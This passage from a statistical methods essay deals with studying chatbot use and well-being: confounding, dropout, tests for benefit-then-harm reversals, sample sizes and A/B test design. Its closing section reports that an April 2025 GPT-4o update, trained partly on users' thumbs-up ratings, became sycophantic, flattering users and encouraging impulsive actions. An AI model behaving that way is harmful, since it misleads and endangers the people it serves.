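| Light | No | 90 | 1.33 | 120 | 2 |

Without adjustment, heavy users average 2.9 and light users 2.1, a difference of 0.80. This overstates the effect of heavy use, because lonely people were more likely to become heavy users. If the researchers compare people who were equally lonely after the first month, heavy and light users have identical scores, so the effect appears to be zero. This adjustment hides the harm, because the harm came about through loneliness in the first month.

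Marginal structural models solve this by weighting people instead of comparing them within groups. Epidemiologists developed them for treatments such as HIV drugs, where doctors give more treatment to sicker patients and the treatment changes how sick they are. Each person's weight is

weight = 1 / probability of the use they actually had, given their history.

A lonely person had a 75% chance of using the chatbot heavily in the second month, so each one who did counts as 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 people. Someone who wasn't lonely had a 25% chance, so each one who did counts as 4 people. The 10 heavy users who weren't lonely also stand in for the 30 people like them who switched to light use. In the weighted data, loneliness no longer influences who uses the chatbot heavily in the second month, but it can still be a result of use in the first. The weighted averages are 2.75 and 2.25, which gives the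 correct difference of 0.50.

With real data, researchers have to estimate these probabilities, and the method works only if they have measured everything that influences both changes in use and later loneliness. If people also chat more after losing a job, and job loss makes them lonely, leaving job loss out will bias the result. The data must also include some people of every kind at every level of use. If only one in fifty contented people chats for two hours a day, that person is weighted to count as 50, and a single unusual answer can change the shape of the curve. Researchers should report the largest weights and avoid drawing the curve at levels of use where a few people determine its shape.

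The method also needs at least three surveys, so that use, loneliness, later use and the final outcome come in the right order. Folk and Dunn's panel has enough, but the Character.AI follow-up has only two. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend three or more surveys, or continuous logging. With enough people at each level of use, the weighted model can include a curve instead of a straight line, and researchers can check it for a bend with the same tests they would use in a trial.

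### People who drop out, and people who quit

Only 37% of the Character.AI panel answered the second survey, mostly because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Roughly nine in ten of those who could still be reached took part.

However, heavy users and contented people were more likely to drop out of the panel. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start lowered the odds of returning by 37%, and each additional standard deviation of well-being lowered them by 27%. This makes simple before-and-after comparisons misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers everyone and the second covers only those who returned, who had been less happy to begin with.

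Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on it to the main analysis. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being. Their main candidate was the number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific, because each standard deviation increase doubled the odds of returning. If people who do a lot of paid surveys also tend to be more isolated, the correction will be inaccurate. Folk and Dunn's panel also shrank, with 979 of 2,149 participants completing all four surveys.

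People can quit a chatbot without dropping out of the study. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and the researchers kept them in the main analysis with their use coded as zero. Without them, the association between final intensity and well-being strengthened from −0.08 to −0.12. Keeping them was right for a study of what happens to users. An analysis of continuing users alone leaves out people who quit because the chatbot was harming them or because they no longer needed it.

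Many quitters never entered the study, however. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month, which excluded everyone who tried it and soon gave up. Suppose 100 people start chatting for ten minutes a day. For 40 of them, well-being falls by 0.5 standard deviations, and they quit within two weeks. For the other 60, it rises by 0.2, and they carry on. The average effect of starting is

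(0.40 × −0.5) + (0.60 × 0.2) = −0.08,

but a survey of people who are still using the chatbot after a month will find a benefit of 0.20.

Leaving out people who quit can even create a reversal. Suppose another 100 people start with an hour a day and the chatbot affects them in the same way, but those it harms become too attached to stop. The survey will then include all of them and show an average effect of −0.08. Light use will appear to help and heavy use to harm, although the amount of use made no difference to anyone's well-being. To avoid this, researchers would have to recruit people when they sign up, record how much they use the chatbot in the first weeks, and keep surveying them even if they quit.

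## Testing statistically for a reversal

A statistically significant curve across amounts of use is not enough to show a reversal, and neither is a significant difference between light and heavy users. Published claims often rest on one of these results.

### What a reversal has to show

To establish a reversal, researchers need to show a benefit at some low dose and a harm at some high dose, on the same outcome and compared with the same alternative. The confidence interval for each effect must exclude zero. Both doses must fall within the observed range, with enough people near each one to estimate the effect.

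Suppose the company's trial of its voice feature gives these results for well-being, in standard deviations.

| | Effect of voice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | +0.10 | +0.03 to +0.17 |
| Heavy users | −0.10 | −0.25 to +0.05 |
| Difference between the groups | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

The difference between light and heavy users is significant (p = 0.02), but the interaction test alone doesn't show that voice helps light users and harms heavy ones. The interval for heavy users runs from a clear harm to a small benefit, so voice may have no effect on them.

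The curve that would show a reversal depends on what the chatbot is compared with. If the comparison is with no chatbot, the effect at zero minutes is zero by definition, so a reversal requires a curve that rises, peaks and falls below its starting level. A test for a peak is not enough here, because it doesn't show that the curve falls that far. If the comparison is with the same chatbot without a particular feature, the gap between the two versions can fall in a straight line from +0.10 to −0.40. The feature's effect then reverses without a peak, so a test for a peak is no use for detecting it.

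### Why a parabola finds peaks that aren't there

The usual way to look for a peak is to fit a parabola,

outcome = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²,

where x is the dose. Many researchers conclude that the curve rises and then falls if b₂ is negative and significant, and place the peak at −b₁ / (2b₂).

A curve that rises and levels off can pass this test. In the invented example below, a chatbot's benefit grows with use up to 20 minutes a day and then stays the same. The last row shows the best-fitting parabola if equal numbers of people are at each amount of use.

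| Minutes a day | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True benefit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fitted parabola | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The parabola peaks at 42 minutes and then falls, even though nobody is worse off at 60 minutes than at 20. A larger sample would make b₂ more significant but would not move the false peak.

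Simonsohn (2017) reports in *Two-lines* that, under realistic conditions, fitting a parabola can produce a peak in every simulated sample from a curve that never stops rising, such as y = log(x). It can also miss a real peak, however large the sample. The cubic curves in the relationship-seeking trial also depend on a chosen formula.

In one study of AI use at work, for example, creative workers rated how much they used AI on a seven-point scale, and a week later their supervisors rated their creativity. The published paper fitted a parabola to 188 pairs of ratings and concluded that moderate users were the most creative. Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed the data in *Bending Over Backwards* and found no significant reversal (p = .81).

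In that study, 38% of the AI ratings were between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% were between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply with use among the many light users. A parabola that rises steeply and then flattens has to turn downwards later, however creative the few heavy users are. When Simonsohn left out the lightest users, the apparent decline among the heaviest disappeared, even though their data were the same. Chatbot use is usually skewed the same way, with many light users and few heavy ones.

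Putting a confidence interval around the peak doesn't solve the problem. *Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (Wood, 2009) describes how to do this by drawing many new samples from the data and fitting a parabola to each. This method estimates the peak's uncertainty well if the true curve is a parabola. But in the invented example, the fitted parabola would peak close to 42 minutes in nearly every sample from a large study.

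### Choosing a test

Five alternatives suit different kinds of data.

| Method | When to choose it | What a positive result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | People use the chatbot for many different amounts of time | The outcome rises with use and then falls | Heavy use may still be better than none |
| Spline | As above, with enough people over the whole range | Benefit and harm at chosen doses | Choices about smoothing can create or hide a bend |
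| Fixed dose categories | A trial assigns a few amounts, or readers need a simple result | Benefit and harm in chosen bands | An average can hide differences within a band |
| Gail–Simon test | A trial randomises a feature among light and heavy users | Opposite effects in different groups | The groups may differ in more than use |
| MCP-Mod | A trial assigns people to four or more doses | The outcome depends on the dose | A curve that levels off also gives a positive result |

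#### Two lines

In the two-lines test, researchers pick a breakpoint and fit one straight line to the data below it and another to the data above. The outcome has a peak if the first line slopes upwards, the second slopes downwards, and both slopes are significant. The true curve need not be made of straight lines, because each line estimates only the average slope on its side.

Researchers must let the two lines have different heights at the split. In the invented example, separate lines split at 40 minutes correctly show a rise followed by a flat stretch. If researchers force the lines to meet at 40 minutes, the first line ends above the true curve, so the second starts too high and falls by 0.04 between 40 and 60 minutes. The parabola produced the same kind of false decline.

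Simonsohn sets the breakpoint with a procedure he calls "Robin Hood," which moves it to strengthen the line with weaker evidence at the expense of the other. This makes a real peak easier to detect, but the breakpoint is not an estimate of where harm begins, so a company shouldn't use it as a usage limit.

The test also needs robust standard errors, which allow outcomes to vary more in one part of the range than in another. A reader showed Simonsohn a case in which the test, run without them, found a false peak about 20% of the time. This matters for chatbot studies because outcomes may well vary more among heavy users than among light users.

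#### Splines and fixed categories

A spline is a curve made of short pieces that join at points called knots. Researchers might place knots at 10, 30 and 60 minutes of use, fit the curve, and compare its height at 10 and 90 minutes with its height at zero. They can then test for benefit and harm by calculating a confidence interval for each difference. They have to assume that the true curve doesn't bend sharply between knots, and they need enough people in the range each piece covers.

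Simonsohn recommends splines for drawing the data but not for testing, because whether a peak appears can depend on the degree of smoothing. That objection is weaker if researchers choose the knots and the doses they will compare before they see the data. *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019) describes tests for U-shapes that don't assume a fixed formula, but researchers still have to know or estimate the turning point beforehand.

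A simpler method is to divide people into fixed bands, such as none, 1–10, 11–30, 31–60 and over 60 minutes, and compare each band's average outcome with that of people who don't use the chatbot. A trial that assigns amounts of use already has these groups. In a survey, the boundaries are arbitrary, and the top band usually has no upper limit.

#### The Gail–Simon test

Gail and Simon's 1985 test suits the company's trial, where the feature is random and light and heavy use come from records made before the trial. The analysts divide each group's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-score. If the two effects have opposite signs, the test statistic is the smaller of the squared z-scores,

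T = min(z₁², z₂²),

and it is zero if the signs are the same. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, give the p-value for two groups as

p = ½ × P(χ² > T),

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom.

In the company's results, z is 2.8 for light users and −1.3 for heavy users, so T is about 1.7 and p is about 0.10. The ordinary interaction test gave p = 0.02 on the same data. The Gail–Simon test is harder to pass because the weaker of the two effects has to be convincing on its own. Requiring both 95% intervals to exclude zero is stricter still, and corresponds to a Gail–Simon p-value below 0.025.

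The test assumes that the groups contain different people and that the estimates roughly follow a bell curve. Held's *gailSimon* provides a function for the statistics program R that takes only the estimates and their standard errors, so outsiders can often test a published claim themselves.

With more than two groups, a significant result shows that the feature helps some group and harms another, but not which ones. Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, give a method for estimating the minimum number of groups that benefit and the minimum number that are harmed. It can also identify individual groups. The chance of any wrong conclusion is at most 5%. For example, a company that divides its users into ten bands of use could report that voice helps at least four bands and harms at least one.

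None of this shows that the amount of use itself causes the difference between groups.

#### MCP-Mod

Drug developers use MCP-Mod, which combines multiple comparison procedures with modelling, in trials that assign patients to different doses. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) notes that the European and US drug regulators both recognise the method. It would also work for a trial that assigned people to 0, 5, 20 or 60 minutes of chatbot use a day.

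Before the trial, the researchers list the dose-response curves they think plausible. They turn each curve into a contrast, which is a set of weights for the groups' average outcomes. If the groups are equally large, the best weight for a group is the curve's height at that group's dose minus the curve's average height over all the doses. The table gives the weights for two invented curves.

| Candidate shape | 0 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
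|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises until 20 minutes and levels off | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Rises and then falls below its start | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.14 | −0.26 |

After the trial, the researchers calculate a z-score for each shape by multiplying each group's average by its weight, adding up the results and dividing by the standard error. The test compares the largest z-score with a threshold that allows for the number of shapes, as *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (2013) explains. If the result is significant, the researchers fit the curves and choose one or average over several.

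MCP-Mod uses the data from all the groups and can estimate the outcome at doses between those in the trial. But Burnett et al. (2020) warn in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* that the method can lose much of its power if none of the candidate curves resembles the true one. Researchers who suspect a reversal should therefore include a candidate curve that rises and then falls.

A significant result shows only that the curve isn't flat, so a chatbot whose benefit levels off at 20 minutes would easily produce one. Even if the shape that falls has the largest z-score, the researchers still have to compare the low and high doses with zero minutes to test for a reversal.

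### The screen-time debate

Researchers have argued for years about whether a little screen time is good for teenagers and a lot is bad. *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2017) analysed a survey in which 120,115 English 15-year-olds reported how long they spent on four kinds of screen activity and rated their well-being on a scale from 14 to 70.

Przybylski and Weinstein fitted a parabola for each activity, on weekdays and at weekends. They then split the data at each peak and fitted a straight line on either side. This was an early version of the two-lines test, which had been proposed on the blog Data Colada in 2014.

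| Activity | Peak of the parabola | Change in well-being per hour, up to the peak | Change per hour, beyond the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and TV, weekdays | 3 h 41 min | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.90 |
| Films and TV, weekends | 4 h 50 min | +0.09 | −1.09 |
| Games, weekdays | 1 h 40 min | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.60 |
| Games, weekends | 3 h 35 min | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.63 |
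| Computers, weekdays | 4 h 17 min | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.89 |
| Computers, weekends | 4 h 39 min | +0.15 | −0.93 |
| Smartphones, weekdays | 1 h 57 min | +0.80 | −0.53 |
| Smartphones, weekends | 4 h 10 min | −0.10 | −0.83 |

All eight parabolas have a peak, but well-being rises significantly before the peak in only three. In four it is flat, and for smartphones at weekends it falls from the start. Most of the results therefore fit a different claim, that moderate screen time goes with no loss of well-being and heavy screen time with a small one. The paper's conclusion that moderate use "is not intrinsically harmful" is closer to this claim than its title is. But Simonsohn later found that splitting the data at the parabola's peak was the least powerful way to run the test, so a better breakpoint might have revealed more rises.

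The sample was so large that even tiny slopes were statistically significant. For films and TV at weekends, well-being rose by about 0.4 points (0.05 standard deviations) between no viewing and the peak. The declines after the peak were larger but still modest. Their average effect size was −0.18, less than a third of the size of the links between well-being and regular sleep (0.58) or breakfast (0.54).

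People past the peak may also still be doing better than people who don't use the device. For smartphones on weekdays, the first line rises by 0.80 × 1.95 = 1.56 points by the peak at 1 hour 57 minutes. If the second line starts where the first one ends, it takes another 1.56 / 0.53 = 2.9 hours to lose that gain. Teenagers would therefore have to use their phones for nearly five hours a day before their predicted well-being fell below that of teenagers who didn't use them at all.

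#### How far the peaks depend on other variables

The peaks in the table come from models that adjust for gender, ethnicity and the deprivation of the area. The paper also gives the coefficients without these adjustments, and some of the peaks are then very different. For games on weekdays, the unadjusted peak is at 3.56 / (2 × 0.33) = 5.4 hours, compared with 1 hour 40 minutes in the adjusted model. Smartphones on weekdays have no peak without the adjustments, because well-being falls from the first minute of use.

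Gender probably explains much of this. Boys played games far more than girls, and girls used smartphones more. If boys also rated their well-being higher, gaming would look better and smartphones worse until the analysis adjusted for gender. The adjustments are sensible, but adding a few background variables moved the peak by almost four hours, and it might move again if researchers could add others, such as friendships or earlier depression.

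#### What later studies found

Przybylski, Orben and Weinstein (2020), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, repeated the analysis with a survey of about 35,000 US children and teenagers. This time they registered the parabola and the split at its peak in advance. The curves peaked at 1 hour 3 minutes for television and 1 hour 19 minutes for other devices. In both cases, the rise before the peak and the fall after it were significant.

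That is better evidence for a peak than the English study provided, but the survey offered only six answers, from "none" to "4 or more hours". The evidence for the rise comes entirely from comparing children who had no screen time, less than an hour, or about an hour. Only about 4% had none, and they may have been unusual in other ways. The researchers calculated that caregivers would first notice a difference at 4 hours 41 minutes of television or 5 hours 8 minutes on devices. Both figures are extrapolations, because everyone above four hours gave the same answer. Caregivers reported both the child's screen time and the ratings of the child, so a parent worried about a child might have overstated the hours.

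Other researchers compared fixed categories of use. *Media Use Is Linked to Lower Psychological Well-Being* (2019) applied one method to three surveys of 221,096 teenagers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Earlier papers had drawn opposite conclusions from some of these surveys, but here the results were similar in all three. Well-being was highest among light users (less than an hour a day), and for most media it fell furthest between moderate and heavy use. Heavy users (five hours or more) were 48% to 171% more likely than light users to be unhappy or to have problems such as depression.

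These percentages sound far worse than Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's finding that technology use explains at most 0.4% of the differences in teenagers' well-being (University of Oxford, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds*). In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) objected that a straight-line correlation hides curved associations, and reported that twice as many heavy users as light users were depressed.

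A large difference in risk and a small share of variation explained can both be correct for the same data. Suppose 10% of teenagers are heavy users, and 20% of them have low well-being, compared with 10% of other teenagers. Heavy users then have twice the risk of low well-being, yet heavy use explains only 0.9% of the variation in who has it. Most teenagers with low well-being are not heavy users, because there are so few heavy users. The difference in risk is more useful to a company deciding whether to protect its heaviest users, while the share of variation explained is more useful for judging how much screen time matters among all the influences on teenagers' lives.

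More recent studies still disagree. *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing* used both squared terms and three equal-sized groups, and found little support for the Goldilocks hypothesis for any screen activity. HealthDay's *Moderate Social Media Use Tied to the Best Well-Being Outcomes in Teens* describes an Australian study of 100,991 students in which moderate users had the best well-being. Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens* defines moderate use as up to 12.5 hours of social media a week.

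The odds ratios that HealthDay reports from the Australian study don't meet the criterion for a reversal. In grades 7 to 9, the heaviest users' odds of low well-being were 2.25 to 3.13 times those of moderate users. In grades 10 to 12, non-users' odds were 1.79 to 3.00 times those of moderate users. These figures come from different age groups, and neither compares the heaviest users with non-users.

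An average can also peak at light use even when many people do best with heavy use or none. The World Happiness Report (2026) found the highest average life satisfaction among girls who used social media for less than an hour a day. But people who used it for at least seven hours a day or not at all were more likely than light users to be either completely satisfied or very dissatisfied. This was especially clear among boys.

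In all these studies the teenagers chose their own screen time, so even a clear peak would not show that cutting down from five hours to one improves anyone's well-being. Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve despite samples of more than 100,000, which suggests that larger surveys of chatbot users won't resolve the disagreement either.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial that compares two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of δ standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, if the number of people in each group is

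n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 15.7 / δ².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the required sample size.

| Group | Effect to detect | People per arm | People in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | −0.20 | 392 | 784 |
| Light users | +0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 |

If heavy users are the top 5% and the company enrols a cross-section of its users, it needs to enrol 784 / 0.05 = 15,680 people to get enough heavy users. Almost 15,000 of those enrolled would be light users, nearly five times as many as the trial needs.

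The alternative is to oversample heavy users by deliberately recruiting more of them. With 784 heavy and 3,140 light users, the trial needs only 3,924 people. A company can pick the heavy users from its logs before the trial, but university researchers without access to logs might have to screen 15,700 people to find 784. Heavy users would make up 20% of the sample instead of 5%, so analysts have to weight the two groups by their real shares before reporting an average for all users.

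#### Allowances for a real trial

With these numbers, each half of the reversal has an 80% chance of being detected. Both halves must be detected to establish the reversal, so the chance of establishing it is 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 516 heavy and 2,061 light users per arm, or roughly 5,150 people in total.

Other features of the trial change the numbers further:

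- If 20% of people drop out, the company has to recruit 392 / 0.80 = 490 heavy users per arm.
- If it measures loneliness before the trial and adjusts for it, the sample shrinks by a factor of 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and last scores. With r = 0.7, about 200 heavy users per arm are enough.
- If only half of the people it classes as heavy users really are, and the rest gain 0.10, the group's average effect shrinks from −0.20 to −0.05. The trial then needs about 6,280 people per arm.

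The adjustment for first scores is cheap, and almost every trial should use it. Misclassification is the most damaging problem.

The harm may also be smaller than 0.20, which is twice the effect on loneliness in the Stanford experiment. To detect a harm of 0.10 in heavy users, the company would need 3,140 of them, or a cross-section of 62,800 users. Large companies run product experiments of that size, but most universities can't. If a university trial with a few hundred participants finds no harm to heavy users, that is very weak evidence that there is none.

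### Several outcomes and cut-offs

Suppose a feature helps light users and has no effect on heavy ones. If researchers test once for harm to heavy users, they have a 2.5% chance of finding one by accident and reporting a false reversal. If they try four outcomes and three definitions of a heavy user, they run 12 tests. The chance that at least one shows a false harm is

1 − 0.975¹² = 26%,

if the tests are independent. Real outcomes and overlapping definitions are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%.

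Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing one main outcome and one definition in advance. If they need several outcomes, they can use Holm's procedure. They compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For four outcomes with p-values of 0.008, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, the first two thresholds are 0.0125 and 0.0167. The first p-value passes and the second fails, so only the first result is significant, although three of the four p-values are below 0.05.

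Researchers don't need an extra correction for testing both benefit and harm, because they can claim a reversal only if both are significant. But both have to appear on the same outcome. A chatbot that improves light users' mood and increases heavy users' loneliness may have both effects on all users.

#### What to register in advance

Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results, helps only if the plan is specific. In the study of AI and creativity, the plan mentioned a parabola but did not list the other variables in the model or explain how the researchers would interpret the curve. The squared term was significant only when the model included those variables (p = .14 without them). In the English screen-time study, Przybylski and Weinstein added the squared terms after plotting the data. They disclosed this, but it means that the parabolas did not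 test a prediction about shape.

A useful plan for the company's trial would settle these points.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected shape | Voice helps light users, and its effect falls as earlier use rises |
| Doses to compare | Under 10 and over 60 minutes a day in the four weeks before assignment |
| Main outcome | Loneliness after 12 weeks |
| Adjustments | First loneliness score and age, and nothing measured after assignment |
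| Smallest harm that matters | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Rule for a reversal | Both 95% intervals exclude zero, in opposite directions |
| Other cut-offs | Repeat with 5 and 45 minutes and with 15 and 90, and report all the results |

Preregistration is less convincing for surveys that are already public, because researchers may have looked at the data before writing the plan. *Improving Transparency* recommends specification curve analysis for such cases. Researchers list every defensible combination of outcome, cut-off and adjustment, run them all, and publish all the results. For the English survey, this would have shown readers how far the peak for games moves when the model includes gender.

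### When the result could be flattening or reversal

Many trials will find a clear benefit for light users and an uncertain effect on heavy users. What the researchers can conclude depends on the interval for heavy users. In each of these invented results, light users gain 0.10, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.17, and the smallest harm that matters is 0.10.

| 95% interval for heavy users | Conclusion |
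|---|---|
| −0.35 to −0.05 | The effect reverses |
| −0.25 to +0.05 | Unclear: the benefit may shrink, disappear or turn into a harm |
| −0.06 to +0.06 | No sign of a reversal, and any harm is probably too small to matter |
| +0.01 to +0.07 | Heavy users benefit too, though probably less |

Researchers are most likely to misreport the second row. Reporting only that voice "had no significant effect on heavy users" is misleading, because readers will take this to mean that voice is safe for these users. It is also wrong to claim a reversal just because the estimate is negative.

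Researchers also cannot claim that the effect is present in light users and absent in heavy ones. Hudson and Shojaie explain that no test can establish that an effect is exactly zero, because a tiny effect looks the same as none. They suggest testing instead whether one effect is many times larger than the other. For safety decisions, it is usually more helpful to report the largest harm consistent with the data.

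An accurate report of the second row would read: "Voice reduced loneliness among light users by 0.10 standard deviations. Its effect on heavy users was less favourable, and could be anything from a harm of 0.25 to a benefit of 0.05. The trial had too few heavy users to tell whether voice harms them." The company could then work out how many more heavy users it needs to study, and decide whether to limit the feature for them in the meantime.

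## Designing product experiments, metrics and usage limits

Chatbot companies already experiment on their products, usually with A/B tests. The company gives a random group of users a new version while the others keep the old one, and each user stays on the assigned version until the test ends. Analysts then compare the groups on logged measures, such as how often people come back, and the company decides whether to release the new version.

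An A/B test is a randomised trial, so it can show how a feature affects people. But a feature that helps light users and harms heavy ones can easily pass if the test lasts only a few days, reports a single average and measures only what the logs contain.

### Minutes as goal, dose and side effect

Companies often take more use as a sign that people like a product. With a chatbot, minutes of use also measure the dose, and a new feature may change how long people chat. In the ChatGPT voice trial, people chatted 28% to 42% longer by voice than by text.

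Suppose the invented company's voice feature makes everyone chat 30% longer. Light users go from 10 to 13 minutes a day, and heavy users go from 60 to 78. In every 100 users, the 80 light users add a total of 240 minutes a day and the 20 heavy users add 360. The A/B test would look like a clear success, although 60% of the extra minutes would come from heavy users, whose well-being the feature lowers.

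Dividing a metric by the amount of use can mislead too. Suppose 1,000 users send 100,000 messages a week and make 500 complaints, or 5 per 1,000 messages. A new feature doubles the messages, and complaints rise 60%, to 800. The complaint rate still falls to 4 per 1,000 messages.

To avoid these errors, analysts should group people by how many minutes they used the chatbot before the test, and report minutes during the test only as a result for each group. To judge whether the feature is good for people, the company needs a measure from outside the logs, such as a loneliness questionnaire.

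### Averages by person and by minute

For each group, the report should give the number of people, the change in minutes and the effect on well-being with its confidence interval. Analysts can then combine the groups by counting everyone equally or by weighting people according to how much they used the chatbot before the test. In this example, heavy users make up 10% of the company's users.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Average effect |
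|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of voice on well-being | +0.10 | −0.40 | |
| Minutes a day before the test | 10 | 60 | |
| Share of people | 90% | 10% | +0.05 |
| Share of minutes | 60% | 40% | −0.10 |

The average by person is the ordinary average treatment effect. The average by minute doesn't measure welfare, because somebody who chats for an hour doesn't matter six times as much as somebody who chats for ten minutes. It is still useful as a warning, because the two averages would agree if the effect were the same at every level of earlier use. A gap between them is therefore a reason for the company to look at each group separately. Here, the people the feature harms account for 40% of the time spent on the product.

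Some common metrics give heavy users more weight by default. If a company measures the share of responses that get a thumbs-up, a person who rates 50 responses counts 50 times. The score can rise because a few heavy users love a feature that most users dislike.

### Why short tests contain too many heavy users

An A/B test usually enrols people as they open the product, so it reaches frequent users first. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half of them visit every day, and the other half each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them heavy users.

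In general, if a person opens the app on any given day with probability p, the chance that a test lasting k days includes them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table applies this to the original version of the voice example, in which 20% of users are heavy. Heavy users open the app every day, and light users open it one day in seven on average. To isolate the bias, the table assumes that the feature has its full effect immediately.

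| Length of test | Heavy users in the sample | Average effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 64% | −0.22 |
| 7 days | 27% | −0.04 |
| 28 days | 20% | 0 |
| All users | 20% | 0 |

A short test exaggerates the harm here, but it would exaggerate the popularity of a feature that heavy users loved. Wang and colleagues show that the bias is usually inversely proportional to the length of the test, so doubling the length only halves it.

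They also propose correcting the bias by recalculating the effect with each day left out in turn, measuring how much the estimate changes when the test is a day shorter, and extrapolating to a very long test. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.33, this reduced the average bias from 0.022 to almost zero. When the simulated feature also had a novelty effect, about a third of the bias remained.

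The method assumes that the feature doesn't change how often people visit, which is doubtful for a chatbot feature that makes people talk longer. It is safer to draw the sample from a list of accounts before the test begins and follow everyone in the sample, including people who never open the app during the test.

### Effects that take months

Longer tests are also harder to interpret, because their results mix what a feature does today with what people have learned from months of using it. Google had this problem with advertisements. Showing more ads can bring in more money at first, but people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to measure this learning.

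One way to measure a test's lasting effects is to give both groups the same version once it ends. Any difference that remains must come from what people experienced during the test. But the company has to wait until the test is over to find out, and Google's tests usually lasted about three months.

The other method gives results while the experiment is running. Each day, Google showed the new version to a fresh random sample of people who had almost always seen the old one, and compared them with people who had been seeing the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so they differed only in what they had seen before. People's willingness to click changed quickly at first, then settled at a new level. These studies led Google to cut the number of ads on phones by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

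A chatbot company could use the daily comparison to measure habituation by asking people who have had voice for three months and people trying it for the day to rate their conversations. This should detect changes like the warm chatbots' fading appeal in the relationship-seeking trial. Loneliness changes too slowly for a daily comparison, so the company would have to give both groups the same version after the test and measure loneliness once any distress at losing voice had passed.

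Three-month tests would delay every release, so Google also looked for shortcuts. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from early measures. A chatbot company could similarly look in its logs for early signs that predict loneliness three months later. Each long test supplies only one data point, so the company would need to run many. Google's researchers warn that a model built on few data points can easily seem more accurate than it is.

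#### A group that gets no new features

Even long tests of single features can miss harm that builds up from many small changes. Platforms such as Facebook therefore keep a holdout group, a random set of users who get none of the changes under test. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that platforms use this group to measure the combined effect of many experiments over a longer period. Collis used Facebook's holdout group for a nine-year study of advertising.

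Suppose a company makes five changes in a year, and each raises heavy users' loneliness by 0.04 standard deviations. The company would need about 9,800 heavy users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a single change, by the sample-size formula for two equal groups. If the effects add up to 0.20, comparing a holdout group that gets none of the changes with everyone else would take only 392 heavy users on each side. The holdout group should still get safety fixes. Some people in it may move to a rival chatbot for the features they lack, so the company should ask about their use of other chatbots.

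#### Asking people how they are

The company should send its well-being questionnaire to a random sample drawn before the test, through a channel that also reaches people who have stopped using the product. If 40% answer, it must invite 980 heavy users per group to get 392 responses. It should also check that the response rate is similar in both groups.

For OpenAI's November 2024 survey of ChatGPT users, Phang and colleagues used a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, which was convenient but couldn't reach people who had quit. The study focused on voice users, but the survey did not appear on phones, where the advanced voice mode had at first been exclusively available. Most of the survey's 11 questions asked how people saw ChatGPT, for example as a tool or a companion, rather than how their lives were going.

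#### When to stop a test

Before the test, the company should also decide how much evidence of harm to heavy users would make it stop early. Suppose it has 392 heavy users per group and measures their loneliness after four weeks. If it stops only when the 95% confidence interval for the feature's effect lies entirely on the harmful side of zero, it has a 2.5% chance of stopping a harmless feature and an 80% chance of stopping one that has already raised loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations. Using an 80% interval raises those chances to 10% and 94%.

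The more cautious rule is probably better, because a false alarm only delays a feature. But false alarms become more likely with every check, so the company should set the number of checks in advance. A feature that passes an early check may still be unsafe, since the harm may take longer to develop.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that had done well in an A/B test. Within days, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

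OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, and this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

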